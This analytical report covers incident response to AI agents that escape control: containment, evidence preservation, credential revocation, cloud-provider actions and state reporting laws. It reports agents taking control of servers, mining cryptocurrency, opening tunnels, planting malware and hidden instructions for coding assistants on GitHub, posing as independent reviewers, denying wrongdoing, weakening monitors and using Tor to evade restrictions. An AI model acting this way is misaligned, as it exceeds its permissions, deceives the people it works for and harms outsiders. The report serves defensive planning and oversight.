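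False alarms are the main objection to automatic stops. The first filter in Anthropic's search for signs of internet use flagged about one transcript in 52. A shutdown rule that broad would have interrupted runs at a similar rate, and engineers would soon have loosened it or switched it off. A live trigger could be narrower than a filter built for a search, but the risk of false alarms may still lead companies to reserve automatic shutdown for a few clear violations and have a person review the rest.

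An automatic stop also fails if the agent can interfere with it. The AI Safety Institute recommends a separate control interface with higher privileges that keeps working if the rest of the system fails. OpenAI's agents gained administrator control of the server that supplied their software, so a stop command that depended on that server might never have reached them.

### Shutting down without destroying the evidence

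Immediate shutdown limits harm but can destroy the evidence of what the system did and where else it is running. Ending the process erases everything the computer holds only in working memory, including commands in progress, open connections, decrypted passwords and sometimes the latest part of the agent's transcript. An open connection may be the only sign of a second copy elsewhere. The single-use machines in practice 1 make this problem worse because they usually lose their disks too when a job ends.

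The Coalition recommends making forensic copies before containment. The order matters because its emergency measures for models with memory include resetting that memory and purging the conversation history, which would erase much of what investigators need. The US agencies recommend automatic shutdown, which leaves no time for copying. The two approaches are compatible only if the operator has already been sending logs to separate storage. Practice 5 calls for tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that are complete enough to reconstruct the agent's actions and reasoning, so that an automatic stop loses only the last moments of activity. If the operator doesn't have such logs, someone has to choose among the following options.

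| Action | What it stops | What it may lose | When it is preferable |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the process at once | All activity on that machine | Working memory, and the disk of a single-use machine | The agent is moving money, machinery or weights, or attacking outsiders, and nobody can cut its connection sooner |
| Cut the network, then take a snapshot | Actions beyond the machine | Open connections, and any files the agent deletes before the copy | Most other cases |
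| Suspend the machine with its memory | All activity on that machine | Open connections | The platform can do it quickly for every instance |
| Restrict the agent and watch it | Only the blocked actions | Very little | No outside party is exposed, and staff can see everything the agent does |

In most cases, responders should disconnect every known instance from the network at the same moment, then suspend the machines, then copy them. If they disconnect instances one at a time, those still connected can react. Responders must make the copies within minutes because an isolated agent can still delete local files, and a program can be set to delete them when it loses its connection. If responders can list the open connections in seconds, they should do so before disconnecting anything.

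An ordinary snapshot often leaves out the memory of the graphics processors that run the model. That memory mainly holds the weights and intermediate results computed from the agent's text, so an investigator who has the weights and the full text can recompute most of what the snapshot missed.

Leaving an agent connected to learn where else it runs is rarely wise. The intrusion at Hugging Face spread across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A company that watches an agent for an afternoon also puts other people's systems at risk, usually without their consent. Watching is easier to justify in a sealed test environment, where the agent can't reach real systems, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both wrong about how well they had sealed theirs.

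### What to keep

The list in practice 5 covers model weights, intermediate checkpoints (copies saved during training), the environments in which the agent ran, network logs, and the actions and tool calls that the system rejected. Rejected actions show what the agent tried to do but a control blocked. The agencies limit the list to what the investigation needs.

The weights are useful because an incident is hard to reproduce. Workshop participants pointed out that an AI system may give different outputs under similar conditions, so the Coalition advises keeping the raw outputs, system prompt, user prompts and settings. A transcript records a single run, but with the weights an investigator can run the same situation many times, change one detail and see how often the behaviour returns. Anthropic revised its first explanation after reruns like these.

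Responders should also save records that the agent had no part in writing. TechRadar recommends logs from the systems that received the agent's requests, stored where the agent can't reach them, because agents have weakened their own monitors. Model suppliers, resellers and other vendors often hold these records, so workshop participants wanted contracts to include commitments on evidence. Whoever copies the records should note when and how, so that later readers can trust the copy.

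Preserving all the evidence creates privacy and storage problems. According to MeriTalk, participants saw a tension between preserving prompts, outputs and records of tool use and protecting the sensitive information in them. National Law Review advises companies to reconcile the new practices with their retention schedules and privacy duties before an incident. A frontier model's weights are also difficult to store because of their size, but instances with identical weights can share one saved copy. Responders can identify these instances by computing a cryptographic hash of each one's weights, a short code that changes if the file changes.

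### Credentials, and why one machine is not enough

Isolating one machine may not stop an agent, because its parts and permissions can extend well beyond that machine. Its harness may run on one machine and its model on another, while its tools belong to several outside companies. A job it has scheduled with an online service will run even if the agent's machine is disconnected. If it has copied an access token, a string of characters that a service accepts as proof of permission, another instance can use the token from anywhere. An agent can also leave instructions for other agents, as OpenAI's agents did on their message board.

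For this reason, workshop participants discussed "authorization-scoped containment", which ExecutiveGov lists among the areas needing more work. Under this approach, responders cut off everything the agent has permission to do, instead of isolating a machine. In practice, they list each account, key and token the agent held or could have read, disable each one at the service that issued it, and withdraw any permission that lets one service act for the agent in another. Disabling an account is better than deleting it, because deletion may remove its history.

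An agent may still have access after the operator revokes its known credentials. Some services accept a token until it expires, without checking whether anyone has revoked it. The agent may have created new credentials that aren't on any list. It may also hold other people's credentials, as OpenAI's agents did, which the operator has to ask someone else to revoke. Giving each agent its own short-lived credentials, as TechRadar recommends, would leave fewer to revoke and make revocation faster, but it wouldn't help with stolen credentials.

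TechRadar criticises the October practices because the four layers they tell operators to monitor omit identities and tokens, which a deployed agent uses to act. The criticism is sound for detection but weaker for response, since practice 6 includes revoking every credential the agent accessed and, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the agencies also refer operators to a separate report on protecting identity tokens.

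Organisations outside AI development have less guidance. In the workshop slides *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, Nelson (2026) describes NIST's general guide as written for cybersecurity incidents. NIST is considering one addition on attacks involving AI and possibly another on misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, but has set no deadlines, according to MeriTalk. For now, a bank that finds its AI purchasing agent overspending has to adapt advice meant for cybersecurity incidents or for AI laboratories.

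### Searching for related instances

Responders use the evidence from one instance to find the others. They search the company's machines, cloud accounts and logs for hashes of the weights, account names, keys, network addresses, and phrases the agents used with one another. They also look for anything that could start the system again, such as scheduled jobs, altered startup files, backdoors in code and hidden communication channels. Under Practice 6, operators should remove all of these.

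Operators should pause similar agents during the search, but similarity is hard to define. They could pause every agent that uses the same model, does the same kind of task, or shares servers and credentials. In OpenAI's case, a pause limited to ExploitGym would have missed the agents in an unrelated research workload that had also used exposed credentials on Hugging Face. Pausing everything connected to the package server would probably have caught more, because agents used the server as both their message board and their way out. It is safer to start by pausing the broadest group with a plausible link, which responders can narrow as they rule agents out.

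A search finds only what the logs cover, and the search method can have the same weaknesses as the system under investigation. Anthropic took this risk when it used Claude to review Claude's own transcripts. Practice 5 recommends that people verify the key facts and that models from outside the original model's family cross-check them. A different model may miss different things, although models trained on similar data could still make the same mistakes.

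The agencies suggest using canaries to catch instances that a search misses. A canary is a decoy, such as a fake password stored where no approved agent should go, that raises an alarm when used. Canaries work best if operators place them before the incident, but an agent that recognises one can avoid it.

### Rebuilding and restarting

Under Practice 7, operators should rebuild from verified baselines of the weights, harness code, tool settings and container images (the packaged software from which machines start). A baseline is verified if it matches a record made before the unauthorized operation began. The AI Safety Institute points to the G7's proposed bill of materials for AI systems as one way to keep such records. The bill lists a system's models, datasets and other components, and uses hashes and digital signatures to show that nobody has altered them.

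Matching hashes prove only that the files are the same. Restoring the original model solves the problem if an intruder tampered with it, but if the model itself departed from its task, restoring it brings back the same model. The institute also concedes that such an inventory does not directly analyse behaviour or detect risks in a running system. After a control incident, the rebuilt environment therefore has to be stronger than the old one.

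Before restarting, operators should check that the monitors, logging, network restrictions, shutdown mechanisms and permission limits all work. They should patch or report the flaws the agent exploited, and confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying the agent's recorded actions. Anthropic did this kind of check when it tested its new monitors on old transcripts, and it found a gap in the offline monitors.

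A replay tests only the route the agent took last time. At OpenAI, a replay might well have passed after the July repair, yet the agents then found a different route. The Vanguard USA reports that the agencies also ask operators to attack their own controls, using both people and AI systems, but to use AI systems only where actions outside the intended scope could not harm critical systems. After an escape, such a test is more informative than a replay because it can reveal weaknesses that nobody has exploited yet.

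Senior leaders should decide whether to restart the system, and should proceed only if they find the risk acceptable. Practice 7 also calls for a written record of the decision and the remaining risk they accepted. The Coalition also recommends getting leadership approval at key stages and bringing systems back gradually under closer monitoring. Approval is a weak safeguard if leaders lack the facts, as OpenAI's leaders did in early July. Someone would have had to ask why the agents had sought control of the server if a restart form had required the leaders to state the reason.

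The agencies also ask for an after-action report. A National Law Review article by a lawyer suggests having a lawyer direct such reports where appropriate, to preserve legal protections against disclosure. This helps the company in court, but it could keep the findings from engineers at other companies facing the same flaw.

### Recovery that does not teach concealment

Recovering from an incident during training can change the system's future behaviour, a problem conventional security teams don't usually face. In reinforcement learning, training makes rewarded actions more likely. If an agent escaped its environment, found an answer outside and earned a reward for it, resuming the run unchanged would keep the behaviour it learned. Penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it could teach it either to stop escaping or to escape without alerting the monitor, because the training signal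 is the same for both.

The agencies recommend "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour behind the incident nor makes future misbehaviour harder to detect. One way is to close the gap in the environment, discard the rewards from affected runs, and return to a checkpoint from before the behaviour was rewarded. Keeping some monitors out of the training signal would give operators an independent way to check the result. The later checkpoints remain evidence, so operators should store them separately instead of deleting them.

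The Coalition for Secure AI suggests using material from incidents in later training, including training from human feedback. This is reasonable for the attacks that the Coalition mainly has in mind, because a model can learn to refuse a malicious prompt. After a control incident, however, the same method could teach the model what its monitors check for. The Coalition also advises tracking which user inputs enter training data, and operators could track incident transcripts and investigators' notes in the same way.

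Returning to a clean checkpoint can be very expensive. In OpenAI's June training run, the message board and the route to the internet were open from the start. If agents earned rewards for using them from early on, the last clean checkpoint would have been near the beginning, and a full correction would have meant repeating most of the run. A company under commercial pressure has a strong reason to decide that the affected rewards were too few to matter. That could be true, but someone other than the team waiting for the model should check it.

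### The first day of the test case

Assume that the company can administer the unapproved cloud account. If it can't, it needs the provider's help from the first minutes.

| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | Record the time, check the list of approved work and call the incident commander. Do not log in to the instances, which could expose a password. |
| 09:10 | The commander orders a stop because no monitor covers the instances, and alerts the legal team. |
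| 09:15 | Use a separate administrator account to list open connections, disable anything that restarts instances, and cut all 100 off from the network together. |
| 09:20 to 10:00 | Suspend the instances. Copy their disks, their memory where possible, and the account's settings and activity log. |
| 10:00 to 11:00 | Disable every key that the instances held or could read. Pause approved agents that share their model, credentials or servers. |
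| 11:00 to 13:00 | Find out who or what opened the account. Look for the weights and measure how much data left. |
| 13:00 to 17:00 | Search all company systems for the same files, keys and addresses. Have people check the main findings. |
| 17:00 to 21:00 | Brief senior leaders in writing on what the team knows, what it suspects and what it can't yet see. |
| Overnight | Watch the canaries and the disabled keys for attempted use, with staff on duty who can order another stop. |
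| Tuesday 09:00 | Leaders decide which paused agents may resume. |

The team disables automatic restarting before it suspends anything because one of the four possible explanations is a leftover job. Such a job would replace the suspended instances with new ones, and responders might mistake this for an agent resisting shutdown. Taking 15 minutes to prepare a simultaneous stop seems acceptable after nine days, unless the first look shows an attack or a large transfer in progress. In that case, the commander should cut the network immediately and accept the loss of evidence.

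After stopping the system, the team most urgently needs to find out whether the weights left the account. If the weights take up one terabyte, a copy could have left over nine days at an average of about 10 megabits per second, roughly the rate of two high-definition video streams. That would not cause a sudden peak in traffic, so the team has to add up the total. If much less than a terabyte left, a full copy did not go out by that route, but a compressed version might be several times smaller. If the account kept no traffic records, then on Monday the team can't rule out that a copy was made, and it should tell leaders so plainly at 17:00.

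The team's next steps depend on who opened the account. If an engineer says the instances are hers, the team should check the account's records and confirm that the instances did only what she set up, because her explanation is convenient for everyone. If the records point to an intruder, the company has a conventional break-in and possibly a theft of weights. If they point to an AI agent, the team has to find the run that launched the instances, preserve its transcript and latest checkpoint, and pause any training that might reward the behaviour.

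The decision on Tuesday is whether to restart the approved agents that the team paused. Nothing in the unapproved account needs restarting. The team may still not know the cause by then, but leaders could reasonably release agents that cannot reach a cloud account or launch new instances, once their monitors and stops have passed a test. The others should stay paused until the team has explained how the 100 instances started.

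## What cloud and platform providers can see and do

If the company in the test case can't log in to the unapproved account, it has to ask the cloud provider to stop the 100 instances. The provider can switch off any machine it rents out, but it usually doesn't know what its customers run on them. Platforms that host content, such as the code-sharing site GitHub, can read what an agent posts but don't control the machine it runs on.

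### What a provider sees

A cloud provider knows the name, contact details and payment method on each account, which machines the customer rents, and how much data enters and leaves them. It also logs the commands that customers use to manage their accounts, such as creating a machine or an access key, and the network addresses the commands came from. The provider can tell from the type of machine that a customer has rented the specialised processors used for AI, but not which model is running or whether anyone approved it.

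A cloud provider mostly can't see a customer's files, working memory or running programs. Contracts and privacy law restrict what its staff may inspect, and customers can encrypt their disks and sometimes the machine's memory. The provider sees more if it hosts the model and sells access by the request, because every request passes through its software. But a copied set of weights would more likely run on plain rented machines, where the provider sees the least.

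Spending is one of the clearer signals. Researchers at Google and its security subsidiary Mandiant have described criminals who use stolen cloud credentials to run AI models at the victim's expense. One thief made more than 500,000 model calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges, according to Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026). Other intruders were more careful. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's alerts, and another disguised a backdoor account as a tool for reducing bills.

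In the test case, the bill might not stand out. If each instance used a machine that rents for $25 an hour, the bill would be $60,000 a day. That would look strange for a new customer paying by card, but not for an AI developer.

Network traffic can be more revealing. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers that an Alibaba-linked research team was using to train an AI model called ROME. Some of the traffic was probing internal networks, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfigured network or an outside intruder. When the violations recurred across several runs, the team compared the firewall's timestamps with its training records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code.

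The agent diverted some of the team's processors to cryptocurrency mining. In one instance, it also opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outgoing connection that lets an outside machine get past the filters on incoming traffic. Nobody had instructed it to do either.

This is the team's account of its own system, but it shows what each party could contribute. The firewall revealed that something was wrong, and the team needed its training records to establish that the agent was responsible. The alert also reached people who could act on it. In the test case, whoever opened the account chose its security services and the address for warnings, so if an intruder or an agent opened it, the provider's warnings may have gone to that intruder or agent.

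### What a provider can do, and what a mistake costs

| Power | What it achieves | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account | Stops all its machines and services together | A legitimate business goes offline, and recovery can take hours after the suspension ends |
| Take snapshots of the disks | Preserves files without stopping the machines | The provider copies private data, possibly without a legal basis |
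| Revoke keys | Ends access for anyone using them | Legitimate programs that share the keys stop working |
| Block traffic | Cuts machines off from some or all of the network | Unrelated customers who share a blocked address lose their connection |
| Trace linked accounts | Finds accounts with the same payment card, contact details, keys or network address | People who merely share an office or a reseller come under suspicion |

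Wrongly suspending a cloud account can disrupt services long after access is restored. On 19 May 2026, an automated action at Google Cloud suspended the main account of Railway, a company that hosts other companies' software. In *Incident Report*, Railway's Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) date the suspension to 22:20 UTC and the return of account access to 22:29, although their own timeline has the first failures at 22:10. The outage lasted about eight hours because the disks, machines and network did not come back with the account, and each needed separate recovery. Services that Railway ran on its own hardware and on Amazon's cloud also became unreachable, because they depended on routing information from a system hosted at Google.

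TechRadar's *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* reports that the suspension was part of a sweep against a surge in abuse, particularly cryptocurrency mining. It also reports that Google had warned the affected users, but Railway maintains that Google contacted no individual customers beforehand. Such a sweep might well have caught the ROME agent. It would probably have missed 100 instances running a language model, because many paying customers run language models on the same machines.

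Companies that sell access to AI models make similar mistakes. On 18 April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, a Latin American financial technology company. Its notice cited many signals of policy violations but didn't specify any. Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions* reports that Anthropic restored the accounts more than 15 hours after a complaint by Belo's chief technology officer went viral, and that he said the suspensions were apparently a false positive.

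Even customers who know their own systems can misjudge a shutdown. Saul (2025), in *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems*, warns that improvised containment can do more damage than the attacker, for example when stopping an agent corrupts data that other systems need. He advises companies to work out in advance how much each option would harm the business and who may accept that harm. A provider knows even less than its customer about what depends on a machine, so it should normally isolate the machines named in a complaint before it considers suspending the whole account. In the test case, the provider could suspend the account without taking that step first if the company can show that the account does no approved work.

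### How a request reaches the right people

A customer can contact a provider through its support desk, an account manager or a specialised incident team. The provider usually secures the buildings, hardware and platform, while the customer secures whatever it runs on them, a division known as "shared responsibility". Amazon Web Services has a team that helps customers around the clock, but only on the customer's side of this division. Someone who isn't a customer generally has to use the abuse desk, which also receives complaints about spam and fraudulent websites.

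Providers probably respond faster to customers that spend more. Railway, which reportedly spends an eight-figure sum with Google each year, filed a top-priority ticket and reached its account manager at 22:22. It regained access seven minutes later, although one of its engineers complained that Google took nearly an hour to engage. Belo had to appeal through an online form. Two cases prove little, but a company that runs powerful models would be wise to agree on an emergency contact with each of its providers in advance.

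The provider's staff first have to match the complaint to a customer. They need an account number, machine identifier or network address, with exact times and the time zone, because providers reassign addresses between customers. Whoever files the complaint should also include log entries showing what the machine did and ask for a specific action, such as "isolate these machines and keep their disks".

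The provider must also verify who is making the request, because someone could use a false report to shut down a competitor. An AI agent could even send one to have its operator's monitoring switched off. The safest check is to call back on a number already on file.

Proving that the machines hold stolen weights is harder. The developer can supply a cryptographic hash of its model, but the provider has to read the customer's disk to check for a match, and it may not have permission to do that until someone has proved the theft. A court can order the comparison, but the provider can't make it if the disk is encrypted with a key that only the customer holds. For a first-day request, evidence from outside the machine is more practical. If the developer's logs show its weights going to a particular address, the provider can check who was renting that address at the time.

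### Contracts, privacy law and borders

Cloud providers routinely enforce their acceptable-use rules, sometimes automatically, although they don't like to cut off paying customers (Gartner, 2021). They differ in how much warning and help they give. Most offer a standard online agreement, which tends to favour the provider, and negotiated contracts for larger customers. In the test case, the company may have negotiated emergency terms for its main accounts, while an employee or intruder opened the unapproved one under the standard agreement. The standard agreement probably makes it easy for the provider to suspend the account, but it doesn't oblige the provider to help someone who isn't the account holder.

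Privacy law restricts what a provider can disclose more than it restricts the provider from stopping a machine. In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that store or process data for the public from disclosing its contents without consent, legal process or another exception. One exception lets a provider give contents to the government if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires it. A hundred instances with no known victim would be very unlikely to qualify. But the authorities can require a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days while they seek a court order. This is probably the most useful thing the police can do on the first day, because they don't have to prove what the instances were doing.

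When a reseller buys computing power in bulk and sells it on, the provider's records may show only the reseller, so a request to identify the user has to pass through another company. Criminals also resell access illegally. Help Net Security describes services that pool stolen access to AI models and sell it to subscribers. One charges about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription would cost $100 to $250. Many unrelated people can therefore be using a key that looks to the provider like one customer's.

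An agent can also spread its activity over several platforms, each of which sees only its own part. In September 2026, Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used a wiki to trade answers on a timed test. Within hours, the German researcher Jonas Wiedermann-Möller was finding more sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). He had given the published data to his own AI agent and told it to search for the odd names and repeated phrases the other agents used. His volunteer group says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 websites. The method worked because the posts were public. To find the same phrases in private accounts, every provider would have to search its own customers' data, which the law restricts much more tightly.

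Legal requests take even longer when the provider is foreign. A US court can order an American provider to hand over data it stores abroad, but has little power over a foreign company with no US business. The police then have to ask their foreign counterparts for help, which often takes months. An informal request may work within a day if the activity breaks the foreign provider's own rules, so the finder should send one without waiting for the formal process.

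### The UK institute and GitHub

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had to work with a platform in July 2026 after agents in one of its tests targeted real people on GitHub. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the test, which compared two cyber ranges (simulated networks for practising attacks). AISI tested seven models and left internet access open so the agents could download tools. The agents took 19 unsanctioned actions, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs.

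The instructions contributed to the behaviour. In some runs, a configuration error led the agent to believe that it had to go outside its scope to solve the challenge. But agents also went outside the scope in runs where they had the information they needed. The institute hadn't told them to stay off other websites or not to deceive people, because it thought models with safety training didn't need such instructions.

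Willison (2026) reproduces the institute's reconstruction of the most serious run, which covers 34.5 hours. The agent searched GitHub for words related to its task and found a project it apparently mistook for part of the challenge. It opened an account and submitted a code change containing malware. It then hid instructions for AI coding assistants in a bug report, emailed both maintainers under invented names, and left a fake message telling the next agent that the change had been approved. An outsider who was suspicious of the change ran the code in an isolated environment, and the agent briefly gained access to that environment.

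When someone warned publicly that the change contained malware, the agent denied it. It used a second account to pose as an independent reviewer and planned to wait a few minutes before posting so the accounts would not seem coordinated. It also edited its earlier activity to look harmless.

On the morning of 28 July, three days after the unsanctioned behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring flagged data leaving through Tor, a network that disguises where traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around GitHub's network restrictions, so the platform's defences indirectly caused the alert. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code change. Within an hour of the alert, they had ended all the runs and isolated the machines. Later that day the institute disabled access to the tested models for all users, and officials briefed the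 National Cyber Security Centre, according to Pinsent Masons.

A cloud provider could have noticed the same Tor traffic, because the addresses of most Tor relays are public. But it would have had little reason to act, since many customers use Tor lawfully. AISI could recognise the traffic as suspicious because it knew what its machines were supposed to be doing.

Stopping the agents did not remove what they had left on GitHub. The hidden instructions could still have misled somebody's coding assistant, and agents in other runs had already reused accounts and material left by an earlier one. AISI couldn't remove these things by itself or contact every affected user. It told GitHub about the activity before publishing its report on 4 August, and GitHub confirmed that some of the actions broke its terms of service. The two organisations then removed the material and notified the users the model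 had interacted with. GitHub also suspended the account the agent had created, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. AISI's post doesn't mention a suspension, and the analysis refers to one account although the agent had used at least two.

GitHub could act on the breach of its terms without first proving a crime. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, argues from the published prompt that the models seem to have found loopholes in their instructions rather than broken them. That distinction affects what AISI should change, but GitHub's rules against fake accounts and malware apply whatever instructions the agent had received.

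GitHub's help was easier to get because AISI is a government body that came forward, identified its own agent and held the transcripts. A maintainer who reported the same accounts as suspicious might have got them suspended, but would have struggled to show that other agents were reusing them. The case also involved an email system and a file-transfer service. AISI says it contacted other affected parties, but it doesn't describe a similar clean-up on either of those services.

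### Proposals to identify customers

On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would make American cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of foreign customers. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security compared this to the "know your customer" checks other industries already carry out. The proposal covers infrastructure as a service, meaning rented computers, storage and networks. It implements a 2021 executive order on malicious cyber activity and parts of President Biden's 2023 order on AI, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Proposed Rule on “Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities” and Artificial Intelligence*.

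Providers would also have to report transactions they know of with foreign persons that could result in the training of a large AI model capable of helping malicious cyber activity. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, which the government can infer from wilful blindness. A provider therefore couldn't escape the duty by ignoring obvious signs. The Commerce Secretary could also grant exemptions, or prohibit or restrict service to customers from certain foreign jurisdictions, according to Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024).

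The proposal does not appear to have taken effect. *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws and policies, lists it as proposed but not enacted, although the entry's summary is based on a March 2025 copy of the document. President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025, which removed part of the basis for the reports on AI training.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have done little in the test case. It concerns foreign customers, and its reporting duty covers training, while the 100 instances are running an already trained model. The rule would be more useful against a copy running on machines rented by a foreign customer, because investigators would at least have a verified name to start from.

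Privacy is one of the main objections to identity checks. Providers would have to collect identity records from many people who have done nothing wrong, and a leak would expose them all. Limiting the checks to customers who rent large numbers of AI processors would address much of this concern, since there are few such customers and the provider already holds their payment details. Checking who rents a machine also doesn't require anyone to read what is on it. However, a determined user could avoid the checks by spreading the work over many small accounts, and the provider would need to trace links between them.

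The costs could also be high. Fenwick's *Commerce Department Proposes Sweeping Know Your Customer & Other Requirements* lists internal and outside audits, government approval of each identification programme, notices about warning signs, and civil and criminal penalties. The proposed definition of infrastructure is broad enough to include services that deliver web content or translate domain names into network addresses. These services can't run a large model, so a rule aimed at unauthorized AI could leave them out. Excluding them would cut the total cost considerably, though the rule would still burden small resellers of AI processors more than the largest cloud companies.

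More seriously, a verified identity may not lead to the right person. In the thefts that the Google and Mandiant researchers describe, the account holder was genuine, but someone else was using the account. Something similar happened during the July intrusion at Hugging Face, when OpenAI's agents launched their attack from an application hosted by the cloud company Modal. A Modal customer had designed the application to let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. The agents ran their code there without breaking into Modal's platform, according to ITWeb's *‘Agents find a way’ as AI attacks evolve*. An identity check would have led investigators to the customer, who hadn't launched the attack.

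Supporters of customer identification can fairly reply that the customer is still the right person to call first, because the customer can switch off the application and hand over its logs. Identification therefore helps people respond to a problem that somebody has already noticed, but it is a poor way to discover one.

A narrower duty might achieve more for less money. It could require providers to staff an emergency contact at all hours, preserve records when they receive a credible report, and tell the finder whether they have acted. The October 2026 practices from NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend channels through which outsiders can report control incidents, but those practices are voluntary and don't clearly apply to a company that only rents out the machines. The European Union imposes some incident-reporting duties on cloud companies, but these cover reports to an authority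 rather than responses to the finder.

### The provider's first day in the test case

What the provider can do on Monday depends mainly on whose account it is.

| Account holder | Who may order action | What the provider can do that day |
|---|---|---|
| The company, with a working administrator login | The company's incident commander | Help copy disks and memory, and look for other accounts in the company's name |
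| The company, but nobody can log in | A company representative whose authority the provider has verified | Isolate the machines, copy the disks and restore the company's access |
| Somebody else | The provider under its own terms, or a court; the company can only ask | Isolate or suspend the machines and preserve records, but disclose little without legal process or the holder's consent |

In the second situation, the incident commander should call the provider at 09:10, when the order to stop goes out, while the legal team sends proof of authority. An invoice or a company email address on the account would support the claim. The commander should ask the provider to cut all 100 machines off from the network together, preserve their disks and delete nothing. The commander should also ask the provider not to alert the account's registered contact until the machines are isolated, since that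 contact may be the intruder or the agent.

If the account belongs to somebody else, the company should make the same request through the provider's abuse desk and any emergency contact it has, while its lawyers prepare to go to court. It should send the police the account details early so that they can ask the provider to preserve evidence. The provider may well decline to suspend a customer at a stranger's request. The company's best argument is evidence that the account used stolen credentials or received the company's model weights, because either would probably break the provider's terms.

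The provider's billing records may also help show whether the weights left the account, which is the most urgent question. Providers commonly charge for outgoing data by volume, so they may have a daily total even if whoever opened the account never turned on traffic logs. At nine cents a gigabyte, sending out a one-terabyte model would add $90 to the bill, an amount easily missed beside the cost of the machines. A low total would make a full transfer outside the provider unlikely, but a transfer to another account with the same provider may be free and missing from that total. The company should ask the provider on Monday to check for such transfers and search for linked accounts, because a second copy could keep running after the first 100 instances stop.

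## Reporting deadlines in California, New York and Illinois

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report certain incidents to the state. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the New York law on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Governor J.B. Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

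New York and Illinois take most of their definitions from California's law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model for state regulation. An event reportable in one state will therefore usually be reportable in all three, but California allows much more time to report it.

### Who has to report

In each state, the duty applies to "frontier developers", meaning people or companies that have trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. If a frontier developer and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer" and has further duties.

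California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, requires every frontier developer to report incidents but lets the attorney general seek penalties only from large ones. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap. A small laboratory that trained a frontier model and concealed an incident would break the law but could not be fined under it.

Cloud providers, customers and outside testers have no duty to report unless they also trained a frontier model. The developer has to report incidents "pertaining to" its models, which seems to include incidents that happen while someone else runs them. If an outside tester finds an agent misbehaving, the developer may not know until the tester tells it, so their contract needs to require prompt notice. Members of the public can also report to the state, but officials only have to review reports from developers.

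The New York law applies only to models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state", according to the amended text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026). A model sold nationwide easily meets this condition, but an unreleased model trained in California and run in a Virginia data centre may not.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

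SB 53 requires a report of any "critical safety incident", which it defines in four branches. New York and Illinois use the same four.

| Branch | What must happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unauthorized access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | Death or bodily injury |
| 2 | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Harm on a catastrophic scale, which can be purely to property |
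| 3 | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Death or bodily injury |
| 4 | A frontier model uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to subvert its controls or monitoring, under two further conditions | None, but the behaviour must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The first branch covers the theft of a model and would also cover self-exfiltration, but only after someone has died or been injured. A developer that learned its weights were on a stranger's server would have nothing to report under this branch if no one had been hurt. SB 53's whistleblower protections contain a broader version of the branch, under which property damage is enough. The legislature didn't use that wording for the reporting duty, although it would have covered more thefts.

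The second branch depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. This is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The phrase "harm resulting from" is more naturally read as requiring that the mass harm has happened, though someone might argue that a smaller harm is enough once such a risk has begun to materialise.

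A single injury is enough for the third branch. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so it is unclear whether the term covers an agent that exceeds its task for an hour but stops when told to. The branch doesn't cover financial loss, stolen data or false information given to the police, however serious. The false homicide tip to the Philadelphia police may also be excluded because it came from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, which may not have used enough computing power in training to count as a frontier model.

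Only the fourth branch can apply before any harm occurs. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Developers therefore don't have to report every test in which they deliberately try to make a model deceive them. The behaviour must also demonstrate a material increase in catastrophic risk, but the law doesn't give a baseline for measuring the increase. A developer could use its own earlier risk assessment as the baseline, but a company that had already rated its model as dangerous might then find that the incident added little risk.

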